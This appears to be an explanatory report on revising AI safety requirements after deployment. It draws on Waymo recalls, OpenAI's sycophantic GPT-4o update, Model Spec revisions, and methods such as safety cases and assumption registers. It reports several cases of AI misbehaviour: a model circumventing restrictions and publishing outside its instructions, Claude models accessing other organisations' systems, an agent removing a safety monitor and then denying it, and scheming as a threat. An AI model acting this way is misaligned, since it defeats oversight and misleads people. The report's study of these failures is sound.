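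NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported a different measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical Amazon systems. Engineers had to get two reviews and document each change before releasing it. If two reviewers each catch half of the errors independently, together they catch 75%. They catch fewer if the second reviewer is less careful after seeing the first one's approval. If the report is right, Amazon strengthened its checks while its goal of keeping the shop running stayed the same.

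### The school-bus recall

An incident sometimes reveals a requirement that already existed. In December 2025, Waymo, which develops and operates driverless taxis, recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, cars that had stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing sometimes set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions.

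Waymo had also designed the cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles. In these incidents, the software calculated that the car might be in the bus's way, so it moved the car. The new software prioritises staying still for a school bus over getting out of its way.

Texas and other states already required drivers to stay stopped for a school bus before Waymo's cars existed. Operating the taxis revealed that this requirement conflicted with another, and that Waymo needed to state which took priority. Waymo's engineers would surely have put the children getting on the bus first if asked before the service began. So the goal was not new, and an increase in journeys had not made an old limit too lenient.

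The system had also changed. The fault appeared only after a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, so the recall was partly an ordinary case of an update breaking something. Passengers would also always have wanted the cars to stop for a flooded lane that could be impassable. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how Waymo's cars, on faster roads, might detect such a lane and slow down but not stop.

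The school-bus incidents continued after the first repair. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that Austin's school district told the regulator about 19 incidents, five of which happened after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about software updates. Those five do not prove that the update failed, because it did not reach every car until 17 November.

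An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. According to a preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up children. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus.

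The car had been right to stop, and the person's answer introduced the error. The formula for the acceptable error rate assumes that human checks only remove errors. If staff at the company in the example wrongly overturned 1 in 10,000 correct decisions, they would use up the whole allowance of one error a year on 10,000 cases, even with perfect software.

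## How AI developers revise model specifications and safety rules after release

Waymo develops the software for its driverless taxis and runs the taxis, so it could change the software itself when running them revealed a missing priority. The largest AI developers are in a similar position. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their models to the public and use them internally, sometimes before release. When something goes wrong, they can retrain the model, rewrite the model specification or change the checks a model must pass before release. They can also revise their *safety frameworks*, the company policies that set out which tests and safeguards more capable models require.

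### Releasing models in order to learn from them

OpenAI at first withheld its early language model GPT-2 from the public because it feared malicious uses. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company then expected a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to world-changing artificial general intelligence (AGI). If progress works like that, developers can learn little about AGI from present systems, and the best they can do is practise extreme caution. OpenAI now expects a long series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. It therefore releases models in steps and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer, a policy it calls *iterative deployment*.

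In June 2020, OpenAI began giving outside developers and researchers access to its models. Its *Language model safety and misuse* reports that misuse often took different forms from those the company had feared most. That is a good reason to watch how people use a model, but it is weaker evidence for wide release, because a small group of outside users might have revealed many of the same problems.

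The policy also depends on progress being gradual. If a new model can do things that no earlier model could, a good record with earlier models proves little about it. OpenAI partly accepts this, describing lessons from earlier models as useful but not definitive for later ones.

Another objection is that the developer learns from harm to the public. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million in spring 2025. Suppose an update seriously harms 1 in 100,000 of the people who use it in a week. Releasing it to everyone would harm 5,000 people in the first week, while a trial on 1% of users would harm 50. But the developer could easily overlook 50 cases among 5 million people unless it was searching for that particular harm.

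If a model's risks became unacceptable, OpenAI might restrict the model to trusted users or release only its outputs. Such limits put fewer people at risk, but if someone is harmed during a limited release, the lessons still mostly benefit the developer and later users rather than the person harmed. The case for releasing in steps is therefore strongest when the harm is small and reversible and the developer notices it quickly.

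### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an updated version of GPT-4o, then one of its main models, to ChatGPT users. The new version was *sycophantic*. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, for example through excessive flattery or agreement. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which raised concerns about users' mental health.

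OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. The sycophancy came from training, in which the model learns to produce answers that score well on several *reward signals*. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

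As a simplified example, suppose a developer trains a model using two scores for each answer, one for quality and one for user approval. An honest answer gets 8 for quality and 5 for approval, and a flattering answer gets 6 for quality and 9 for approval.

| Weight on quality | Weight on approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 70% | 30% | 7.1 | 6.9 |
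| 60% | 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

The honest answer still scores higher than the flattering one after a single change that moves ten percentage points of weight to approval, but two such changes together reverse the order. A team that tested each change alone would have found nothing wrong.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Its automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well, but it was a poor safeguard because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating the update had trained the model on. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the trial users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

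By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, copied on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the mistake to relying too much on short-term feedback and not allowing for how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

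OpenAI then changed its release procedure so that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a release even when user trials look good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' impressions. The company also added tests for sycophancy, planned to let volunteers try some models earlier, and promised to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this update in advance, so organisations whose staff used ChatGPT had no warning to recheck its answers.

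The Model Spec already required ChatGPT to avoid sycophancy, and OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time. But OpenAI reported that many people were now asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. A domain assumption about what people wanted from the product had become out of date. The change made sycophancy more harmful, because flattery does more damage to someone deciding whether to stop taking medication than to someone drafting a birthday message.

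OpenAI's candour about the decision makes its account more credible. The new rule will matter most when a model has excellent ratings and the only argument against releasing it is that a few testers feel uneasy, as in April 2025, when OpenAI relied on the ratings and released the model.

### Failures during internal use

Developers can also learn from their staff's use of a model before releasing it to the public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that works without supervision for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they met a technical restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour, so the company paused internal access.

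Many of the usual safeguards checked one action at a time, on the assumption that a series of acceptable actions would have an acceptable result. At the hospital that sorts referrals, for example, an AI agent might have permission to open letters, write summaries and email GPs. If it emailed one practice a summary about another practice's patient, it would breach confidentiality using only permitted kinds of action.

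OpenAI responded by building new tests from the failures and training the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also introduced a monitor that tracks the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. OpenAI then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

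The replay favours the safeguards, because OpenAI designed them in response to failures like these. It used only a small set of situations, and the model did not necessarily attempt the same thing each time. A tougher test would use kinds of failure the designers had never seen.

Even this limited use affected outsiders. In one case the model published a result it had been instructed to post only on OpenAI's internal messaging service. OpenAI quickly withdrew it, but other people had already seen the result and built on it. The effect was harmless, perhaps useful, but the case shows that a developer cannot always undo what a model does during an internal trial.

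Use of a system can also lead its developer to relax a safeguard. OpenAI deliberately made the monitor cautious at first, and has since adjusted it to interrupt people less often, with the intention of not weakening it. Staff notice every needless interruption, but a harmful action that the monitor misses may go unnoticed. Rasmussen described this imbalance, in which people feel the burden of caution but cannot see where work becomes unsafe.

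### Cutting live internet access at Anthropic

Anthropic's change began with a false assumption about its test environments. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In all four, evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. The models were running without the safeguards against cyberattacks that released versions have, as is normal when testing what a model can do.

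Anthropic at first found only three of these incidents. It had searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet, but had left out some records that should have been included. After finding the fourth incident in the omitted records, it scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

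The wider search is much better evidence than the original one, but finding all four known incidents is only a modest test of it, because a search with a 60% chance of spotting each incident would still find all four about 13% of the time. Claude may also be less likely to recognise misbehaviour that it regards as reasonable.

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases in which Claude had taken actions it should not have on real websites, including working around access limits. Anthropic considered these cases much less serious than the earlier incidents and found that they had minimal real-world effects. Some involved US government websites, so the company briefed the White House and notified each agency.

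Anthropic then removed live web access from its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Newsradio 95 WXTK's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026) adds that the company is improving its monitoring and plans to report on its models' behaviour more often.

Here too, the requirement already existed implicitly, since Anthropic would surely have objected to its tests interfering with other people's websites if anyone had asked beforehand. The new rule makes predicting Claude's behaviour less important, because a model with no internet connection cannot submit a form on a real website. But the four earlier incidents happened in environments that were already supposed to be offline. So the rule will work only if someone checks the connection, for instance by trying to reach an outside address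 from the test environment before each test and cancelling the test if the attempt succeeds.

The rule can also make evaluations less realistic. Evaluators can build copies of websites, but a copy may omit whatever leads a model to misbehave on the real site, and a model that recognises the copy may act differently. The rule also does not cover ordinary internal use, where Anthropic found some of the cases. An organisation that gives Claude access to the web therefore needs its own limits on what Claude may do there.

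### From detailed rules to five values

OpenAI published a reorganised Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Seven months earlier, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) had described the document as the company's formal framework for how its models behave. The revised version groups the guidance under five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises:

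- *Faithfulness to human intent* means understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it. OpenAI treats this as the foundation.
- *Harm minimisation* means staying within firm safety limits and taking account of the foreseeable effects of an action.
- *Honesty and transparency* cover what the model knows, what it does and how sure it is.
- *Human agency* means making people better able to understand their situation, reach their own decisions and carry them out.
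- *Care* means paying attention to the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work.

The main reason OpenAI gives is that models are becoming more capable. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company argues that models taking more consequential actions must "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive", because instructions do not cover every situation. For example, the agent that returned letters to GPs to keep the hospital's backlog below 50 obeyed its instruction, but a model faithful to the hospital's intent would have inferred that the hospital wanted patients to be seen sooner.

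However, a model that acts on its own idea of what people want can also go wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI companies closely, quotes the new Spec on this danger in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). To avoid this, OpenAI wants the model to mention what the person may have overlooked and then leave the decision to them. Mowshowitz finds the new version much like the old one in philosophy and practice. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they do not teach a model what to do when the values conflict.

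Two of the new rules closely match failures that developers had seen in use. One forbids the model to get around a restriction by delegating the task or acting indirectly. The other requires it to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless it is explicitly instructed otherwise. The second rule would have applied to the kind of mistake in Anthropic's four incidents, in which models acted on real systems after evaluators had told them they were in a simulation. The resemblance suggests that OpenAI learned from such failures, but its staff could also have foreseen them without any incident.

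A new Spec does not immediately change a model. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that its models do not yet fully reflect the text and that it is still exploring ways to train the values into them. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) points out that only a week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. In the GPT-4o update, by contrast, the model's behaviour changed while the Spec stayed the same. A deploying organisation that reads only the Spec could therefore miss a change in behaviour or prepare for one that has not happened.

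Some of the revisions could still affect an organisation that relied on OpenAI's defaults. OpenAI has retired most of its detailed style guidance and wants models to adapt to what people prefer. It has also added guidance on using past conversations and memories. If a GP once asked the hospital's system for shorter replies, the model might later omit its reasons from that GP's replies. The hospital may then lose the explanations that GPs use to catch wrong decisions. It could prevent this by instructing the model to include its reasons.

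### When a revision loosens a commitment

In the October revision, OpenAI made it easier to override the safety rule that models should control and communicate the side effects of their actions. It was a *root-level* rule, which only OpenAI can set aside, and is now a *user-level* rule, which a user can explicitly override. OpenAI also expanded the guidance that accompanies the rule. Mowshowitz regrets the demotion, although the answer he got from Anthropic's model Claude Opus was that it would make no practical difference because of what users could already do.

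Whether it matters probably depends on who is affected by the side effects. Someone tidying their own files should be able to tell an agent not to worry about deleting a few. But if a hospital booking clerk gives the same instruction, patients may bear the consequences. A hospital that depended on the root-level rule should now write its own rule.

Mowshowitz also objects to OpenAI removing advice to be curious and to love humanity when it cut style guidance. He thinks loving humanity is not a matter of style. How OpenAI classifies such advice matters because people are likely to examine a cut to a value much more closely than a cut to formatting advice.

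An earlier revision loosened the Spec for a different reason. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that the company wanted people to be able to explore, debate and create "without arbitrary restrictions". OpenAI also wrote what it intended to be a complete list of reasons for refusing a request. Such a list makes refusals more predictable, but a model limited to it has no grounds for refusing a harmful request that OpenAI did not foresee.

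Safety frameworks are harder to judge because developers write them expecting to revise them. OpenAI says it built revision into its Preparedness Framework so that the framework would not preserve obsolete methods. This is sensible, since a fixed limit can become too lenient or stop measuring the right thing. But if the company can change a limit just when it would delay a release, it has promised only to respect the limit until it decides to change it, which is less than it appears to promise. Chopra's argument about software that relaxes its own requirements also applies here.

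Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. In 2025 the company launched Claude Opus 4 under the policy's stricter AI Safety Level 3 measures. Mowshowitz, in *Claude 4 You*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that these measures make the model harder to steal and limit its use for developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic presented the step as a precaution, but Mowshowitz argues that it was necessary because a developer that might need such protection soon already needs it. His argument is strong where the harm would be catastrophic, since waiting for proof of danger leaves the model unprotected in the meantime.

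The policy has since reached version 3, under which Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. In one report, Anthropic explains that it removed some passages because they could help people misuse AI or reveal commercial secrets. An internal team and some outside reviewers can read the removed text and comment on whether Anthropic was right to remove it. The reports give outsiders more to check, but publishing them does not itself limit what the company may release, because a developer can disclose a risk in full and still decide to accept it.

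### Whether use drove the changes

OpenAI's new launch checks and its safeguards for long-running models are best explained by what the company learned from seeing its models in use. In both cases, it identified a failure and made a change that directly addressed it. In the GPT-4o case, it also acted despite favourable ratings, which would be surprising if it had cared only about pleasing users. Concern for its reputation could have led to the same decision, because a model that flatters hundreds of millions of people is much more embarrassing than one that flatters a few in a trial.

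Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because of what it thought the model might be able to do. Public use could not have prompted them, because the public did not yet have the model. The stated reason for the October Model Spec concerns future, more capable models, but some of its rules resemble responses to past failures.

Politics may have influenced Anthropic's decision about web access. Some of the websites belonged to government agencies, and the company had briefed the White House, so it had good reason to act even though the effects were minor. Concern about the earlier, more serious incidents could also explain the decision. The order of events is consistent with both explanations.

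Several companies changed their public rules or reports at about the same time. OpenAI began reporting incidents under a new disclosure framework in September 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Microsoft published rules for its own AI the same month, as Constantin notes, and Anthropic's October report was part of an effort to publish such reports more often. This timing would be a coincidence if each company had been learning only from its own failures. Public pressure, competition to look responsible, or learning from one another's incidents could explain it.

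Commercial motives are hardest to identify when a company loosens a rule. If users complain that a model refuses harmless requests, the company has learned something from use and also has a financial reason to respond. Investors who want faster growth would push in the same direction. One way to distinguish the motives would be to see whether a company removes a popular feature when use reveals that it is dangerous. Doing so despite losing customers is better evidence of the company's priorities than relaxing an unpopular rule, which attracts customers.

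OpenAI's stated aim is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The company cited dangers to the public when it withheld GPT-2 and benefits to the public when it adopted iterative deployment, so this aim can justify either policy. Between the two decisions, OpenAI changed its forecast of how AI would develop and the amount of risk to the public it would accept in order to learn.

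## Methods for keeping safety requirements valid during use

OpenAI and Anthropic made several of their revisions after a model had misbehaved. A deploying organisation can do some of this work earlier. Before deployment, it can ask what might change and decide what the system may do without a person's approval. Once the system is running, the organisation can check whether the assumptions behind its safety requirements still hold. Researchers have tried few of these methods on AI systems in real use, so the case for them rests mainly on argument and on experience in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

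### Looking for consequences before deployment

Software teams usually design for a near future much like the present. Darby, Sawyer and Bencomo developed the *Consequences and Futures Model* in *Speculation for RE* to widen that view. The model is a large chart that a team works through together, covering the organisation, the technology, the people who use it or are affected by it, and the wider world. The team describes the technology and the values behind it, then speculates about the future using five prompts: exaggerate a trend, oppose one, break with convention, follow an analogy, or imagine that a past decision had gone differently.

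At the referral hospital, someone exaggerating the trend towards automation might imagine a department where no consultant under 40 has ever sorted a letter. Someone imagining a break with the convention that GPs write frankly might suggest that GPs will mention cancer in every letter to get their patients quicker appointments. The team then has a list of possible consequences but no estimate of how likely they are.

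The model draws on three well-known cases of unintended consequences. People used Apple's AirTag trackers for stalking, and both sides in the war in Ukraine used DJI's commercial drones for reconnaissance. The third is Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu built for the UK Post Office. Defects in Horizon created false shortfalls in the accounts of subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run post offices. The Post Office trusted Horizon's records and prosecuted subpostmasters who did not make up the difference from their own money. Hundreds suffered financial penalties, some went to prison and some took their own lives. Darby and colleagues observe that nobody in charge seemed to find it suspicious that so many people of good character had apparently turned to theft just as the Post Office introduced Horizon.

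A workshop might have prompted the Post Office to ask what it would do if Horizon were wrong. The case cannot show that it would have, because Darby and colleagues already knew the outcome and used the case to build the model.

Darby and colleagues tried the model in three two-hour workshops in 2022. Five academics and postgraduates discussed internet search in one, and staff from a large telecoms company discussed digital twins (virtual copies of physical things) in the other two. Participants produced many ideas and were mostly positive. Darby and colleagues judged the workshops by what people said and how engaged they seemed, and they state that the model is not a tool for prediction. To test its practical value, researchers could have some teams list possible harms using the model and others list them in ordinary risk meetings of the same length, then count how many of the harms that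 later occurred were on each list.

The company's staff suggested that digital twins might deskill workers, but didn't discuss it further. Darby and colleagues suspect that the staff were nervous of criticising a technology their managers had already adopted. A hospital should therefore hold its workshop before it signs a contract, and invite people with less reason to defend the purchase, such as GPs and patients. Someone also has to turn the ideas into requirements or assumptions to monitor, a stage the academics didn't reach because they ran out of time and energy.

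### Setting limits on autonomy before deployment

An organisation can also decide in advance when an AI agent must stop and hand over to a person. Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Regret Dominates Surprise*, propose basing this decision on a score for *regret*, the extent to which a different available action would have been safer. Engineers begin with a question that would suit one of Darby and colleagues' workshops: "How could the system succeed functionally but fail ethically or safely?" They then choose the scores at which the agent must change its behaviour. While the agent is running, software calculates

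DRI = min(1, P × S / T)

P rises with the number of times the agent has recently prompted the user. S combines how slowly the user responds with how often they refuse or abandon a task. T is the user's remaining trust, which starts at 1 and falls as regret builds up. By default, the agent may continue while the score is below 0.6. At 0.6 it must interrupt its task or switch to a safe mode, and at a higher threshold it must call a person.

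In one example, an agent reminds an elderly person to take medicine. The person takes 15 seconds to respond instead of the expected 5, which contributes to an S of 1.58. After two unanswered prompts, P is 0.135 and trust (T) is 0.8, so the score is 0.27. After five, P is 0.212 and T is 0.6, so the score is 0.56. If trust stayed the same, a sixth prompt would raise the score to 0.65 and the agent would have to interrupt its routine.

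The method also uses a sensor for *surprise*, an outcome the engineers did not anticipate. Almohammadi and colleagues simulated what happens when this sensor freezes. A method that relied only on surprise failed silently in 96 of 100 runs, and the full method in none. The comparison was bound to favour the full method, which also uses the regret score, because a frozen sensor cannot detect surprise. The data were synthetic, and the researchers defined a false alarm by the score's threshold, without checking whether anyone was in danger. The simulation was more useful for choosing that threshold. When they raised it to 0.8, two of the five safety properties they had specified held in only 1% of runs.

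The researchers also applied the score to recordings of seven language models responding to AgentHarm, a set of test requests for an agent to use tools for harmful tasks such as fraud.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused without the score | Refused or blocked with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.5% | 100.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.1% | 90.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.8% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 0.6% |
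| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Nemotron-Ultra-550B | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Hermes-405B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The score helped only the two models that already refused most harmful tasks. Almohammadi and colleagues explain that models that rarely refused had carried out the task before the score reached the threshold. The result for Llama-3.2-3B fell slightly. A check that only blocks actions cannot lower the result, so changes of 0.6 points are probably noise.

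The researchers also graded the models inconsistently. For most models, they searched the replies for refusal phrases, which counts "I do not have access to those tools" as compliance. They give conflicting accounts of how they graded GPT-OSS-120B. For Claude Haiku 4.5, they weighted the score by the severity of each type of harm, such as 9.5 for cybercrime and 4 for copyright. An agent in normal use would have no such weight unless something had already recognised the harm. They also report no results for harmless tasks, so the rate of needless refusals is unknown.

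The score would miss the referral hospital's main hazard, an urgent letter left in the routine pile. The GP would not know about the mistake and would have no reason to complain, so nothing in the logs would raise P or S. A simple limit on permissions, such as requiring approval before the agent returns a letter to a GP, does not depend on these signals and is easier to check.

### Recording assumptions when the system goes live

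Limits on an AI agent cannot ensure that people do their part, such as a nurse reading carefully or a GP writing a full letter. Lehman and Ramil recommend that organisations record the assumptions behind a program, even those that are true at the time, and review them when planning each new release and periodically between releases. If a specification leaves a decision to a developer, the developer should either document it as an exclusion or have someone formally approve it and add it to the specification.

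The hospital can build on these rules by giving each assumption an owner, who has to respond if it fails, and an observable sign of failure. Three entries in its register might look like this:

| Assumption | Owner | Sign that it has failed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPs describe warning signs in the letter whenever the patient has them | The doctor responsible for relations with GP practices | A monthly comparison of 50 letters with the GPs' own notes finds a warning sign missing from a letter | Consultants read every letter from that practice while the hospital looks for the cause |
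| A nurse finds at least 90% of the urgent letters that the software has marked routine | The head of outpatient nursing | The nurse misses 16 or more of 100 test letters in a quarter | A second nurse also rereads the routine pile, and the hospital reassesses the safety case |
| Booking staff find an appointment within 14 days for every letter marked urgent | The outpatient manager | An urgent patient still has no appointment on the seventh day | The hospital opens an extra clinic |

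The third sign appears while the hospital can still prevent harm. The first may appear only after a patient has waited too long, so the hospital would also want to know about likely causes, such as a practice starting to write its letters with AI.

The owner of an assumption needs the authority and money to respond if it fails, but someone else should also look for the sign of failure. If the Post Office had recorded the assumption that Horizon's accounts were correct, the sign of failure could have been a sudden rise in shortfalls across many branches. An owner at the Post Office or Fujitsu might have dismissed that sign because, according to Darby and colleagues, the contracts gave both organisations reasons not to believe reports of faults. At the hospital, someone outside the nursing department should therefore count the letters that the nurse misses.

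A register can include only assumptions that somebody has noticed, and people will not read a very long register. The hospital can choose entries by asking how many more patients would wait too long if each assumption were false. Lehman and Ramil also suggest counting changes to the requirements and assumptions for each part of a system, because frequent changes show where to take extra care. They based their rules on studies of how software evolves, and those studies did not compare organisations with and without a register.

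### Measuring whether the assumptions still hold

A *safety performance indicator* is a measurement that supports a claim in the safety case, with an acceptable range that the organisation sets in advance. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes these indicators in its template for systems that keep changing. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, also includes them. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety case templates for Britain's defence research laboratory, cite UL 4600 as a standard that sets high-level objectives without prescribing exactly how to meet them. Organisations then have the difficult task of finding indicators that would reveal a failure.

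The hospital's existing trigger for reassessment is the nurse catching fewer than 90% of the software's mistakes two months in a row. The software makes about 100 mistakes a year, or eight a month. Missing one of the eight gives a catch rate of 87.5%, which is below the limit. A nurse who catches 90% on average will miss at least one in 57% of months, so the trigger will go off in about a third of all two-month periods even though nothing has changed, and staff would soon learn to ignore it.

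The hospital can get a steadier estimate of a nurse's catch rate by adding test letters to the routine pile, such as old urgent letters that the software wrongly marked as routine. The table shows how often a nurse with a given true catch rate would set off the alarm.

| Test letters each quarter | Alarm if the nurse misses | True catch rate 90% | True catch rate 80% | True catch rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
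| 25 | 6 or more | 3% | 38% | Over 99% |
| 100 | 16 or more | 4% | 87% | Over 99% |

Both versions of the test rarely raise a false alarm and almost always detect a fall to 50%. A fall to 80% would double the number of patients who wait too long, from 10 to 20 a year. The smaller test would usually miss this fall, while the larger test would detect it in most quarters. Test letters may also make the nurse more alert, since they would add about eight mistakes a week to the two or so real ones. In that case, the measured rate would hold only while the testing continued.

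The check on GPs' letters has a similar weakness. If 50 letters about patients with warning signs contain no omissions, the true rate of omission could still be as high as 6%, or 120 of the hospital's 2,000 such patients. A monthly check can reveal a serious problem, but it can't show that the hospital is meeting its limit of 1 in 200. Even a year of checks with no omissions, covering 600 letters, would only lower the highest plausible rate to 0.5%, or 10 patients, which is equal to that limit.

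Bloomfield and colleagues also recommend that staff periodically review incident reports and the log of known hazards to check whether each hazard still occurs about as often as the designers assumed.

### Keeping the safety case up to date

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for using its Gemini 2.5 Pro model internally. The company argued that the model was not capable of causing severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing objectives its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) found that the case did not properly define when it would stop being valid. Google DeepMind expected it to cover the model's immediate successors for four months, but did not connect that period to anything measurable.

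The reviewers also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within Google DeepMind or throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees. Without a clear boundary, nobody could say when use of the model had spread beyond what the case covered. Google DeepMind also had commercial reasons to improve some of the abilities that the model supposedly lacked. Planning, for example, makes a model more useful and could help it scheme.

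Barrett and colleagues want safety cases to state both re-evaluation triggers and validity limits. A validity limit is the point where the case no longer applies. The hospital's triggers and limits might be as follows.

| What changes | Trigger for reassessment | Validity limit |
|---|---|---|
| The software | The developer announces an update | The hospital installs a version that the case does not cover |
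| Where the hospital uses it | Another department asks for the system | The system starts sorting that department's letters |
| What the software can do | Tests show that a new version can email GPs | The hospital allows it to send emails |
| Known threats | Another hospital finds letters containing hidden instructions to the software | Tests show that such instructions change this hospital's decisions |

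When the case no longer applies, the hospital has to return to a version the case covers or sort letters by hand, so it needs to keep enough staff who can still do the sorting.

Under the template by Lee and colleagues, an organisation has to show after each update that it followed its change procedure, that the new version is not significantly worse than the previous one or an alternative system, that the indicators have stayed within their ranges, and that someone has approved the revised case. Comparing each version only with the one before it is risky. Suppose the hospital's software misses 5% of urgent letters, and each update adds half a percentage point. If the hospital tests each version on 2,000 letters, it cannot distinguish an increase that small from chance, so every update passes. After six updates, the software misses 8%. Even if the nurse still catches 90% of the mistakes,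 16 patients a year (1 in 125) now wait too long. The hospital should therefore also compare each new version with the one it originally approved.

Keeping so much evidence current takes a lot of work. Lee and colleagues warn that continuous operational data can cause overload, that arguments are difficult to revise automatically, and that common standards and tools are lacking. Suppliers may also change a model without telling the organisations that use it. For example, six people each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing Google DeepMind's case. The case lasted four months, so if they had started on the day it took effect, they would have finished with one month left.

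An organisation can save effort by matching the depth of a review to the size of the change. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance how much certain settings may change, an idea some regulators have adopted as change plans. They also suggest releasing updates in stages and repeating old tests to check that performance has not worsened. Postponing every update until a full review is complete would also be risky, because the version in use may have a critical flaw.

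Operators in aviation, rail and nuclear power maintain their safety cases throughout a system's life, but their systems generally change more slowly than AI models. Lee and colleagues tried part of their approach on a system for evaluating government tenders, in which the language model GPT-4o replaced one of two human reviewers. They compared the two arrangements on 200 synthetic tenders but did not follow the system through an update, so the trial does not show whether an organisation could keep a safety case valid for years.

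### Recording what the system optimises

A safety case may describe a system's behaviour accurately without explaining what its developers trained it to pursue. Gilbert and his colleagues use the term *reward report* for a document that records what a system optimises and the reasons for any changes to that objective.

For example, the developer might explain in one entry that it originally trained the hospital's software to match consultants' decisions. In the next, it might explain that, because the clinics were full, it added a penalty for marking a letter urgent when the patient turned out not to have cancer. The hospital could then see that the new version will probably mark fewer letters as urgent. It would know to check whether the software still marks as urgent at least 95% of the letters that describe warning signs, even if its overall accuracy has improved.

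A record that always shows the original settings next to the current ones also helps people notice the combined effect of small changes, like those that may have made GPT-4o flatter its users. Under Lehman and Ramil's rules for documenting changes, the record would also include which problem prompted each change and why the developers chose that solution.

The hospital may have trouble obtaining this information, because developers often treat training methods as commercial secrets. It can at least record changes to its own prompts, which also affect a general-purpose model's goals. Even a complete record of training would show only what the developers rewarded, and a model can learn to do something else that happened to earn the same reward during training. The hospital therefore still has to test how the model behaves.

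### When revision becomes an excuse

All these methods make safety requirements easier to revise, which an organisation could abuse. If the nurse's catch rate fell, managers could relax the limit from 1 in 200 to 1 in 40 and update the safety case. Every indicator would then be back within its range, but patients would be no safer. If an organisation can always do this, its requirements only describe what the system already does.

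Forbidding revision would prevent this abuse, but it would also preserve requirements that have become too lenient. Horizon shows how much harm an organisation can do by refusing to reconsider a belief. A better answer is to make requirements harder to weaken than to strengthen.

One safeguard is to have someone else approve the change. At the hospital, the manager responsible for sorting times should not be able to relax the 14-day rule. A patient safety board that includes patients and can suspend the software could decide instead. Barrett and colleagues advise outside reviewers to try to show that a system is unsafe, because the people who wrote the safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it. Approval gives less protection if the same executives appoint the board and control what it sees, so the board should have direct access to the test letters and incident reports. Barrett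 and colleagues also warn of circularity when AI systems help write the monitoring software that will later oversee AI.

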